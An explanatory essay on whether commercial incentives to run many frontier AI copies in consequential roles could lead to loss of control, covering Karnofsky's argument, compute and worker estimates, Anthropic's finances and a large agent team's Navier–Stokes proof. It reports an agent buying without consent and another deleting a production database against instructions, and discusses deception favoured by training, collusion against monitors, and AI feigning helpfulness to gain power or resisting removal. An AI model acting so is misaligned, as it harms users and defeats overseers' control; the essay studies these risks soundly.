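# Economic Incentives to Deploy Frontier AI at Scale and the Risk of Losing Control

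## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, earn money by running those models for customers and by using them in their own work. They can earn more by running more copies, and still more when customers let those copies do important work. Some researchers argue that this ordinary pursuit of profit could lead, without anyone intending it, to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, or can do so only by accepting great losses.

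Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the argument in a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Most of the essay defends the blunter claim that AI systems with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity if they all tried to, because they could rival it in numbers and resources. The economic argument is in an appendix, where Karnofsky expects that, by default, people will make AI systems "incredibly numerous and powerful" largely through their own efforts, because it is profitable, and will end up in a vulnerable position. In his scenario, a company builds an AI system that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, and soon runs it in huge numbers (his illustration is several hundred million copies). The copies earn money and look for ways to run more copies. Over time, AI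 systems take part in high-level company decisions and perhaps operate cars, robots, military drones and aircraft. If the systems turn out to be hostile, people will already have given them most of what they need to overpower humanity.

Karnofsky put the point more starkly in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He suggested that the best strategy for a hostile AI system might be to stay helpful and honest while people put it in charge of more and more. By then he worked at Anthropic, a frontier developer, and had a large financial stake in it through his wife, its president and co-founder. He also gave roughly a 50% chance that things go well even if humanity stays reckless, so he treats the danger as serious and avoidable.

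### The four premises

Karnofsky does not number his steps, but the argument comes apart into four:

1. Running more copies of a model is profitable.
2. Giving the copies consequential roles is profitable.
3. Large numbers and consequential roles together raise the damage one failure can do, and the cost of switching the systems off.
4. Some failure, through misalignment (an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers or users did not intend) or through malfunction, is likely enough to matter.

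Premises 1 and 2 are economic claims about prices, wages and competitors. Company accounts and adoption figures can support or undermine them. Premise 4 is technical because it is about what training does to a model and how well developers can find and fix any resulting problems. Premise 3 is partly technical and partly economic. Whether one fault spreads through thousands of copies is an engineering question, but a hospital could keep operating with its AI systems switched off only if it had kept enough staff.

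The conclusion depends on all four premises. If extra copies were not profitable, companies would run few of them and most failures would stay small. If consequential roles were not profitable, a great many copies might answer questions, but a person would decide whether to act on each answer. If both were profitable but copies failed independently and customers could switch them off without much loss, society would deal with failures one at a time, as it does with software bugs. And if serious failures were rare enough, the copies would form a vast and dependable workforce, and relying on it might be no more alarming than relying on electricity.

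The argument also assumes that much of the harm from loss of control would be an external cost, meaning that it would fall on people other than whoever made the decision. A company that bore all the losses from a disaster would have a commercial reason to prevent one, but because others would bear much of the harm, profit alone would lead companies to take more risk than society would choose.

Karnofsky also makes the broader claim that AI could defeat humanity, and he says wide deployment is not strictly necessary for this danger. If people kept human-level AI on a tiny share of the world's computers, the remaining computers would be available to any AI system that broke into them and copied itself, which he thinks could in many ways be worse. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that the world could manage or usefully employ hundreds of millions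 of new AI workers within about a year, but finds the takeover conclusion plausible without them. These points don't refute the economic argument, but they do mean that deploying fewer copies would not automatically make the world safe.

The argument also assumes that AI systems will be capable enough to escape control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, names three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity. Premises 1 to 3 explain how the environment comes about, and premise 4 covers propensity along with simpler breakdowns, but none of them covers capability. In February 2026 the report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, below the level that loss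 of control would require, and that the time agents could work unaided was increasing fast. It also found that experts disagree widely about the likelihood of loss of control because they disagree about all three conditions. Its view of the economics is closer to Karnofsky's, in that it says commercial incentives, strategic pressure and the hope of a lasting early lead all shape decisions about deployment.

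### Models, copies and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs match examples or earn good ratings. Anyone who has the finished weights and suitable chips can run as many copies of the model as the chips allow.

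AI labour differs most from human labour in that each running instance is a copy. A firm needs only computing power to run another copy of a model, whereas it has to find a second accountant. One copy does not equal one worker, since a copy may work much faster than a person and still fail at tasks a person finds easy. A more useful unit is the human-equivalent worker, the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day on tasks the AI can do.

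Copies of one model share the same weights, so they also share any flaw in them. A common-cause failure occurs when a single fault makes many copies fail together, and premise 3 depends heavily on how often this happens. The LessWrong post *It's 2030 and we fucked up* (July 2026) argues that copies with different instructions resemble a group of employees who can check each other's work, which is a reason to doubt that copies act as one. But if models kept their own agendas whatever their instructions, a hundred copies monitoring another copy could all collude with it. The disagreement is therefore about which parts of a model's behavior its instructions can change.

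Developers need computing power, or compute, both to create a model and to run it. They pay for training compute once, when they create the model, and for inference compute every time someone runs it. They count and sell the output in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Karnofsky compares the two expenses to the large sum Microsoft spent developing Windows and the small cost of running it on one computer. Once a developer has paid for training, it has a financial incentive to keep selling tokens as long as each one brings in more than it costs to produce.

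A chatbot gives its output to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, with little or no human approval of each step. Developers also use agents inside their own companies, often before releasing the model, and this internal use is called internal deployment. What an agent can do depends on its surroundings as well as its skill. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish two parts of those surroundings, affordances and permissions. An affordance is a resource or channel through which an AI system can affect the world, such as internet access. A permission is an authorisation to take a given kind of action, such as spending money.

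A case they recount shows the difference between an affordance and a permission. A user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that works through a web browser, to find the cheapest option for a purchase. OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before buying anything, but it bought the item without asking. It was able to do so because it had the affordance, even though it lacked the permission. Premise 2 is in effect a claim that companies profit by granting more affordances and permissions, because every approval they drop saves somebody's time.

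Misalignment can arise without anyone putting a bad goal into the system. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded reaching the spot and collecting the coin equally, and the agent had learned the wrong goal.

The 2022 essay takes hostile AI systems as a premise. Karnofsky gives his reasons for expecting them in a later Cold Takes essay, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* When a human judge rates a model's answers, a model that says whatever the judge will believe earns the same ratings as a truthful model where the judge is right, and higher ratings where the judge is mistaken. Over many rounds, training therefore favours deception that the judge cannot detect. He extends this argument to agents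 that make plans, and adds that gaining power and resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal. He uses "aim" only in the sense that a chess program aims for checkmate when it picks moves that lead towards it, with no desire or malice involved. His case also assumes that developers race ahead without specific countermeasures, so it describes a default that they could change.

Premise 4 rests on other kinds of malfunction as well as misalignment. Stix and colleagues argue that these would still happen occasionally even if researchers solved alignment completely. Misalignment is also distinct from loss of control, because good enough safeguards might contain a misaligned system. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) make that distinction in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, then grade 19 studies of properties such as strategic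 deception and self-preservation. They rate loss of control "weakly plausible", based on the direction and quality of the evidence, which comes mostly from artificial settings. The rating is not an estimate of probability, and it covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

### What counts as loss of control

Definitions of loss of control differ mainly over how hard it must be to regain control. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The glossary of the 2026 edition keeps that wording, but its chapter on the subject describes cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The change matters for premise 3 because the newer wording covers a society that knows how to switch off its AI systems but cannot bear the consequences. The older wording arguably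 excludes that society, since it has a clear path to regaining control.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on the newer wording by describing the damage that regaining control might cause. Stopping an out-of-control system could mean shutting down data centres, networks and, in the worst cases, the power supply, damaging supply chains and life-support equipment. The paper also distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against human control, from accidental loss of control, which can happen without a hostile system. For example, people might depend on AI for so long that they lose essential skills, or cannot agree to switch it off. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish active loss of control from passive loss of control, which comes from over-reliance, and their chapter covers only the active kind. Karnofsky's scenario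 is active, but the wide deployment he expects could produce either kind.

Other definitions are much wider. One is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary aid to complying with the AI Act. The Code refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Uuk and colleagues similarly define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Read literally, such definitions already cover an agent that cheats on a test. Stix and colleagues think the Code's drafters meant something more serious, because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, meaning one with a significant impact on the European market.

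To bring some order to this, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. From these they derived three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. A coding agent deleted a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In "CyberChain Reaction", a fictional scenario from the research organisation RAND, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
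- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The example is human extinction.

About $1.4 billion of damage separates deviation from bounded loss of control, a figure adapted from the US government's threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data. Eight of the 12 scenarios count as bounded and four as strict. None falls below that figure, so Stix and colleagues do not consider deviation to be loss of control proper.

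In principle, the scheme sorts events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but it uses the same dollar estimate for both, so it cannot identify an outcome that does little economic damage but is permanent. Stix and colleagues also exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain, although profitable deployment could lead to a prosperous world that people no longer steer. They do acknowledge that loss of control can happen so gradually that nobody can say when it occurred.

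## How many copies can be run

A company can profit from extra copies only if it has the chips to run them. Frontier developers have many chips because training requires them, and a training run takes vastly more computing than running one copy of the finished model continuously for a year.

As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token, while running it takes about two because the weights no longer change. A developer that trained a model on 10 trillion tokens has therefore done enough arithmetic to generate about 30 trillion tokens with it. A person who thinks in words for an eight-hour day might get through roughly 250,000 tokens, so 30 trillion would cover more than 100 million such days. The developer can also use the same chips again the next month.

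### Karnofsky's 300 million copies

In the 2022 Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky assumes that the human-level system would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. So the developer could use the same amount of compute again to run 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky notes that this is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He calls this a starting point because he expects the copies to help increase their own numbers.

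The number of copies that can run at once depends on how fast the chips are. If the training run lasted a year, the chips used for it could run 300 million copies at a time. If it lasted three months, they could run over a billion, but would use the same amount of compute in three months instead of a year.

Both inputs come from the "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who estimated the compute that transformative AI would need partly by comparison with the human brain. Karnofsky chose values that fit an early arrival, around 2036. His training figure is about ten times Cotra's central estimate of the compute available in that year, and near the 30th percentile of what one of her methods implied would be necessary. His figure for the compute needed to run each copy is about a tenth of her central estimate. He notes that her central assumptions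 would give even more copies. For simplicity, he reads her report as predicting a single system from a single enormous training run, though he notes that she meant to set bounds rather than make that prediction. The figure of 300 million copies is therefore conditional on a 10^30-operation training run producing a system with human abilities.

### Counting tokens

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, based its estimate on the chips OpenAI already had. Its October 2025 article, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimates how many tokens OpenAI's models generate in a day, then divides that by the number of tokens that match one person's working day.

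As a first step, Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many tokens OpenAI's models were handling each day. The first estimate was based on computing power. From press reports, Epoch AI inferred that OpenAI was running models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. This was about 44% of its chips, and the rest were used for training and experiments. Those 480,000 could perform roughly 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate was based on usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. If each took 4,000 tokens, and customers' own software added another 25%, the total was about 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of about 19 trillion.

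The second step is harder because there is no obvious way to convert a model's tokens into human thought. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI had the equivalent of almost 80 million workers. But this assumes a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a human one, so Epoch AI also tried a conversion based on finished work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has a set of software tasks with known human completion times. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. At those rates, OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

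Epoch AI combined the approaches and estimated a median of 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. The median is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. Because the top of the range is about 750 times the bottom, I would not rely on anything more exact than "probably millions".

Dividing the same computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, about 10^15 operations a second, gives a much lower figure of around 100,000 workers. (Epoch AI describes this as 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures imply about 70 times.) The difference matters for Karnofsky's calculation because his running cost is based on similar brain comparisons. For the tasks they can do, models seem to need less computing power than a brain-based estimate suggests.

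A more recent estimate provides only partly independent support because it uses Epoch AI's method. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate how many top AI researchers one developer's chips could match if models reached expert level. They assume that OpenAI could generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day and divide this by 500,000, the average number of tokens that models used on AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours. The result is 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for a factor of ten either way, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. The estimate depends on expert-level systems costing about as much to run as today's, and they might well cost more.

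Token volumes have also grown a great deal since Epoch AI's calculation. In its third-quarter 2025 results, Google (2025) reported that customers were putting 7 billion tokens a minute through direct connections to its models. A year later the figure was nearly 32 billion, up 40% from three months earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 46 trillion a day, excluding Google's own products. Growth was faster on OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports 5.4 trillion tokens for the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion for the last full week of November 2026.

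These volumes include text that a model reads, whereas Epoch AI was trying to count only the tokens a model generates, so the same conversion would overstate the number of workers. It would turn Google's 46 trillion tokens into 6 to 190 million workers. The difference matters more as agents spread, because an agent calls a model many times in one task and, as OpenRouter points out, may re-read its own work dozens or hundreds of times. Agents' share of tokens on OpenRouter's platform rose from 19% to 79% in the same year. Much of the 46-fold growth there is probably re-reading, so the supply of AI labour has grown less than token volumes have.

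### The same sum for a recent model

Karnofsky's method also works for models of roughly today's size. Suppose that a model took 10^26 operations to train and needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, which is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. Running the model with as much compute as its training used would generate 5 × 10^14 tokens. The table converts this into worker-years of 365 eight-hour days and does the same for OpenAI's estimated daily output in 2025.

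| Tokens per human working day | Basis | Workers matched by 19 trillion tokens a day | Worker-years from 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Thinking speed | 79 million | 5.7 million |
| 800,000 | Software tasks, low token use | 24 million | 1.7 million |
| 8 million | Software tasks, high token use | 2.4 million | 0.2 million |

This estimate of roughly 0.2 to 6 million worker-years is far below Karnofsky's 300 million because the training run is 10,000 times smaller than the one he imagined. The recent model makes up some of the difference because it needs 2 to 60 times fewer operations for eight hours of work than the roughly 3 × 10^18 implied by his assumptions. The real gap is somewhat wider, since his copies work around the clock and his 300 million years would be nearly a billion if counted in eight-hour days.

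Larger training runs would raise the number, but less than proportionally. Under a common recipe, developers enlarge the model and its training text in equal proportion. A run using 10,000 times as much compute would then produce a model 100 times larger. Each token would take 100 times as much compute to generate, so the compute used for training could generate 100 times as many tokens. If the larger model still needed the same number of tokens for a day's work, that would come to between 17 and 570 million worker-years. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million falls inside this range, so his arithmetic holds up reasonably well for the kind of system he had in mind, which is far larger than present models.

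Greater efficiency could close some of the gap without a larger training run. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, partly because of better hardware and substantially because of better software. They argue that if AI systems did all AI research, even the current pace of improvement would multiply the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. A developer could instead use the savings to let each copy reason for longer, which would produce better work from a similar number of copies.

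Training compute is also a poor guide to how much AI labour a company runs over a year. At 19 trillion tokens a day, OpenAI would have generated 5 × 10^14 tokens in 26 days and continued to generate more. In practice, the amount of AI labour depends on how many chips a developer sets aside for running models, which depends on how much it is willing to spend.

### What the unit leaves out

For tasks that models can't do, the number of human-equivalent workers is zero, however many chips a company has. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers could solve in hours or days, and running a million copies of it would not necessarily help. They similarly argue that a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Epoch AI warns against concluding that 7 million people are about to lose their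 jobs, because most jobs combine tasks that a model does well with others that people still have to do because the model can't do them at all.

The unit also doesn't show how much human help the copies get. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, having passed one-to-one in June. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The 3.1 figure also measures running time, so an hour in which an agent makes no progress counts the same as an hour in which it finds a bug.

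An hour of a model's running time is not equivalent to an hour of human work, because models and people work at different speeds. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second, which 2.2 million copies could produce if each generated 100 tokens a second. Those copies would do the work of 2.4 million to 79 million people, depending on how tokens are converted into human labour. If the copies were slower, more of them would be needed to do the same work. Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions of copies therefore depends on his assumption that each one works at about human speed, and a company could get the same labour from far fewer, faster copies.

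Epoch AI assumed that chips running a model achieve only 5% to 30% of their theoretical peak performance, which is one reason its estimate is so uncertain. When a model processes a long document or works on a long task, the chips often wait for data from memory, so the long jobs that companies most want agents to do may yield fewer tokens per chip. Karnofsky's calculation doesn't account for this because it treats operations in training and in running a model as interchangeable.

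Human help and failed tasks lower the number of human-equivalent workers, while better use of the chips would raise it. Because of these corrections, the number is useful for rough comparisons of scale but a bad basis for predicting what a given number of copies could accomplish.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Millions of human-equivalent workers may be millions of copies in unrelated conversations. Most of the copies behind a chatbot never communicate with each other, and each one stops working when its user closes the window. Karnofsky fears copies that act together, so it matters how many copies anyone has managed to run on a single task.

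People usually run only a few copies at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, uses data from the first half of 2026 to show that just over 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other work, manage three or more agents at once at some point in a week. Mathematicians have used larger teams. The prompt for one OpenAI proof included an instruction to divide the work among up to 64 agents in parallel. According to Scientific American, letting many AI systems communicate is a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references.

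The largest well-documented team of AI agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The problem was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that a flow can break down when a smooth force acts on the fluid.

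On September 1, OpenAI split agents into groups and gave each group a version of one of several famous problems. For the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it doesn't. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and send messages within their own group. Nearly 100 of them worked for about 50 hours and solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, so they moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the new result. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of around 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can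 check every step.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens in solving Navier–Stokes. By the conversions in the table, this is between 45 and 1,500 worker-years of output in under four days. Even 1,500 years of ordinary office work would not have solved the problem, so a count of human-equivalent workers understates what the agents did in this case.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem used a small fraction of the company's capacity. The team generated about 35 billion tokens a day, roughly 1/500 of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's daily output a year earlier, although each token from the newer, more capable model may have cost more. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated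 that the roughly 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

The case is good evidence that thousands of copies can pursue one goal and build on each other's results, but weaker evidence that millions could, or that copies could do this without people. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, decided where to move the agents, and arranged the exchange of ideas between groups. According to Quanta Magazine, the agents also built on a strategy that two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years. Mathematics suits large teams unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof, so 9,999 failed attempts do little harm if one succeeds. In research more generally, Chan and colleagues expect extra workers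 to duplicate each other's efforts, and some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. A company that ran 500 teams of this size would have 5 million agents at work, but it would need 500 problems that it could divide in this way.

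## Why developers profit from running more copies

A developer with enough chips can run millions of copies, but chips are expensive, and the developer will keep them running only if the work is profitable. Premise 1 is that it usually is. Competition strengthens the incentive to run more copies, but a company with no rivals would have it too, because much of a model's cost comes before the first sale.

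### One large cost and many small ones

Because a developer pays for training only once, its profit can grow faster than its sales. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and each dollar of sales requires 15 cents of computing. The developer breaks even at just under $1.2 billion in sales and keeps 85 cents of each dollar after that. Its profit is $1.55 billion at $3 billion in sales and $4.1 billion at $6 billion, so doubling sales multiplies profit by more than two and a half.

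Karnofsky's comparison with Windows fits this pattern, but an extra copy costs an AI developer more than it costs Microsoft. Microsoft spends almost nothing on one more copy of Windows because the customer supplies the computer. An AI developer has to supply chips for as long as the copy runs, which limits how far it can cut its prices. Developers also replace their best models within months, so they have little time to recover the cost of each one. They therefore profit more from running many copies now than from running a few for years.

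### Why doubling both kinds of compute more than doubles output

More chips help a developer in two ways, since it can run more copies and can also train a better model for all of them to use. Epoch AI has a simple model of how the two combine. Let T be training compute, I inference compute, and f(T, I) the useful output, such as lines of code of a given quality. Epoch AI makes two assumptions:

1. With T fixed, doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much. In symbols, f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is the output from each unit of inference compute.
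2. A developer can swap one kind of compute for the other. If it divides training compute by x, it can keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by x^c. In symbols, f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c).

Developers make such swaps in practice. They can train a small model for longer than usual, so that it matches a larger model's quality but takes less compute to run. Or they can use less compute in training and let the model attempt each problem many times, keeping the best answer. The number c measures the rate of exchange between training compute and running compute. If c is 1, a developer that trains with a tenth of the compute needs ten times as much to run the model at the same quality. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests a value around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

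The second assumption holds for any x, so we can set x = T. Training compute on the right-hand side then becomes T/T = 1, which gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). By the first assumption, this equals g(1) × I × T^c. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c.

In the table, a developer starts with one unit of each kind of compute (10^26 operations in Epoch AI's example). The column for c = 0.5 shows the results if training is a weaker substitute than Epoch AI thinks.

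| Training compute | Inference compute | Output if c = 1 | Output if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

Doubling both training and inference compute costs twice as much and yields 2^(1+c) times the output, which is more than double for any c above zero. The extra gain arises because one training run improves every copy. An employer that doubled both its staff and the training each person received would have to pay for each employee's training separately.

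Epoch AI sets several limits on this result. Developers can usually trade one kind of compute for the other only across a few orders of magnitude. The result still holds if the trade works only while the ratio of T to I stays within certain bounds. But even within those bounds the result must eventually fail, because every product needs some minimum amount of compute. No developer can generate an original token with less than about one operation, and beyond some amount of training a model stops getting better at a given task. Epoch AI therefore expects increasing returns only for some number of doublings. The first assumption can also fail earlier for work that many copies can't usefully share, which Chan and colleagues expect to be true of research.

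The formula also measures output rather than revenue, and Epoch AI holds prices fixed. If a developer gets four times the output for twice the cost, it can halve its price and still earn as much per dollar of compute, provided it sells everything. If the price falls further, the expansion lowers its return. So far, lower prices have greatly increased use. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that compute costs were plummeting but usage grew even faster, so total spending kept rising.

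### Anthropic's accounts

In October 2026, Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, published a prospectus for its first public sale of shares. It reported revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of the year, 14 times the figure for the same period of 2025. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of this revenue came from business customers who pay by usage. When copies of Claude do more work for these customers, Anthropic's revenue rises almost automatically.

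Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in those six months, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Kahn gives the rise in that cost as 135%, which implies about $1 billion a year earlier, when it would have consumed nearly 90 cents of each dollar. After paying it in 2026, Anthropic had about $13.9 billion left for research, staff and everything else. These came to slightly more, so it made an operating loss of $693 million. (It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge: as the company's valuation rose, so did the value of notes that investors could convert into shares.)

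Anthropic also told investors that it earned more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. According to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of compute costs in the second quarter of 2026, a ratio of 2.08. Those costs include computing for research as well as for customers. Counting only the cost of serving customers, the first-half ratio would be nearly seven. But the claim leaves out salaries and other expenses, and it holds for only one quarter. Over the half-year, Anthropic earned $1.82 of revenue per dollar, based on the total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

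The ratio has changed a lot in two years. The early 2025 figure comes from Parekh (2026), *AI: Anthropic’s S-1*, and the early 2026 figure is the half-year figure minus the second-quarter figure. Josh You of Epoch AI puts compute and infrastructure spending for the latest quarter at nearly $10 billion in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Revenue per dollar of compute and infrastructure |
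|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 0.4 | $0.40 |
| October–December 2025 | about 2 | $0.67 |
| January–March 2026 | 4.7 | about $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | about $1.70 |

Up to the middle of 2026, these accounts fit Epoch AI's formula surprisingly well. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute spending rose 3.83-fold. If c equals 1, output should grow with the square of compute, and 3.83 squared is 14.7, close to the 14-fold rise in revenue. The close match must be partly luck, because revenue also depends on prices, software improvements and how many customers a company wins from competitors.

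In the third quarter, however, compute spending rose by almost 80% while revenue rose by 47%. Anthropic had run short of capacity under its long-term contracts, so it used $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, about half the quarter's total, which it said cost "significantly more". It made an operating loss of $567 million, although $2 billion of its costs were charges for matching employees' donations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating margins of 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third, excluding those charges and stock-based pay. At these margins, profit rose by only about $0.3 billion while revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Lower prices and contractual discounts also reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. By these adjusted margins, running more copies was still profitable, but far less so than the 15-cent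 serving cost would suggest.

Much of the growth comes from customers Anthropic already has. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. About 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous 12 months. A human consultancy could hardly increase its work for existing clients ninefold in a year, because it would have to hire and train more consultants.

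OpenAI's figures are weaker evidence than Anthropic's. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to audited accounts reported by the writer Ed Zitron, verified by the Financial Times and cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. By August 2026 its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, up from $13 billion a year earlier, according to Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion. If its revenue for the whole year were $40 billion, it would take in 80 cents per dollar spent on compute. Its revenue and compute spending have both roughly tripled in a year, so there is no sign that its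 revenue is growing faster than its compute spending, as Anthropic's has.

Running extra copies can be profitable for OpenAI even if the company loses money overall. It may earn money on every token it sells but spend more than that on future models. In that case, selling more tokens is one of the few ways to reduce the loss without cutting research.

### From an opportunity to sell to a need to sell

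Anthropic has signed computing contracts that run for years, partly because short-term computing costs so much more. It can therefore cut back less easily when demand is weak than a developer that rents chips by the hour. Kahn put its commitments in October at $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. An amendment to the prospectus on November 2 raised the total to about $895 billion, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure. Eight days later the figure was $900.9 billion, with payments stretching to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

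Anthropic's customers have committed to far less than it has. Many can reduce their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in future contracted revenue, little more than 1% of its later commitments. It has been offering discounts for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would pass some of the risk on to customers. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Otherwise it would not have the cash to meet its commitments.

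Under a fixed contract, running another copy on an idle chip also adds nothing to the developer's chip bill. Suppose a developer owes $100 million a year for chips and could sell their full output for $200 million at its usual price. If customers buy only half the output at that price, the $100 million in revenue pays for the chips and leaves nothing for research. Selling the other half to new customers at a quarter of the usual price would bring in another $25 million with no increase in the chip bill. A developer renting by the hour would refuse that sale because the extra chips would cost it $50 million. The developer with the fixed contract has an incentive to accept it, and to look for uses of AI that nobody would have paid for at the usual price.

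The payments are large even relative to Anthropic's growth. The November 10 amendment lists $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The total due by the end of 2030 is $451.6 billion, so payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year. To bring in two dollars of revenue for every dollar of those later payments, Anthropic would need about $235 billion a year, three and a half times its third-quarter rate.

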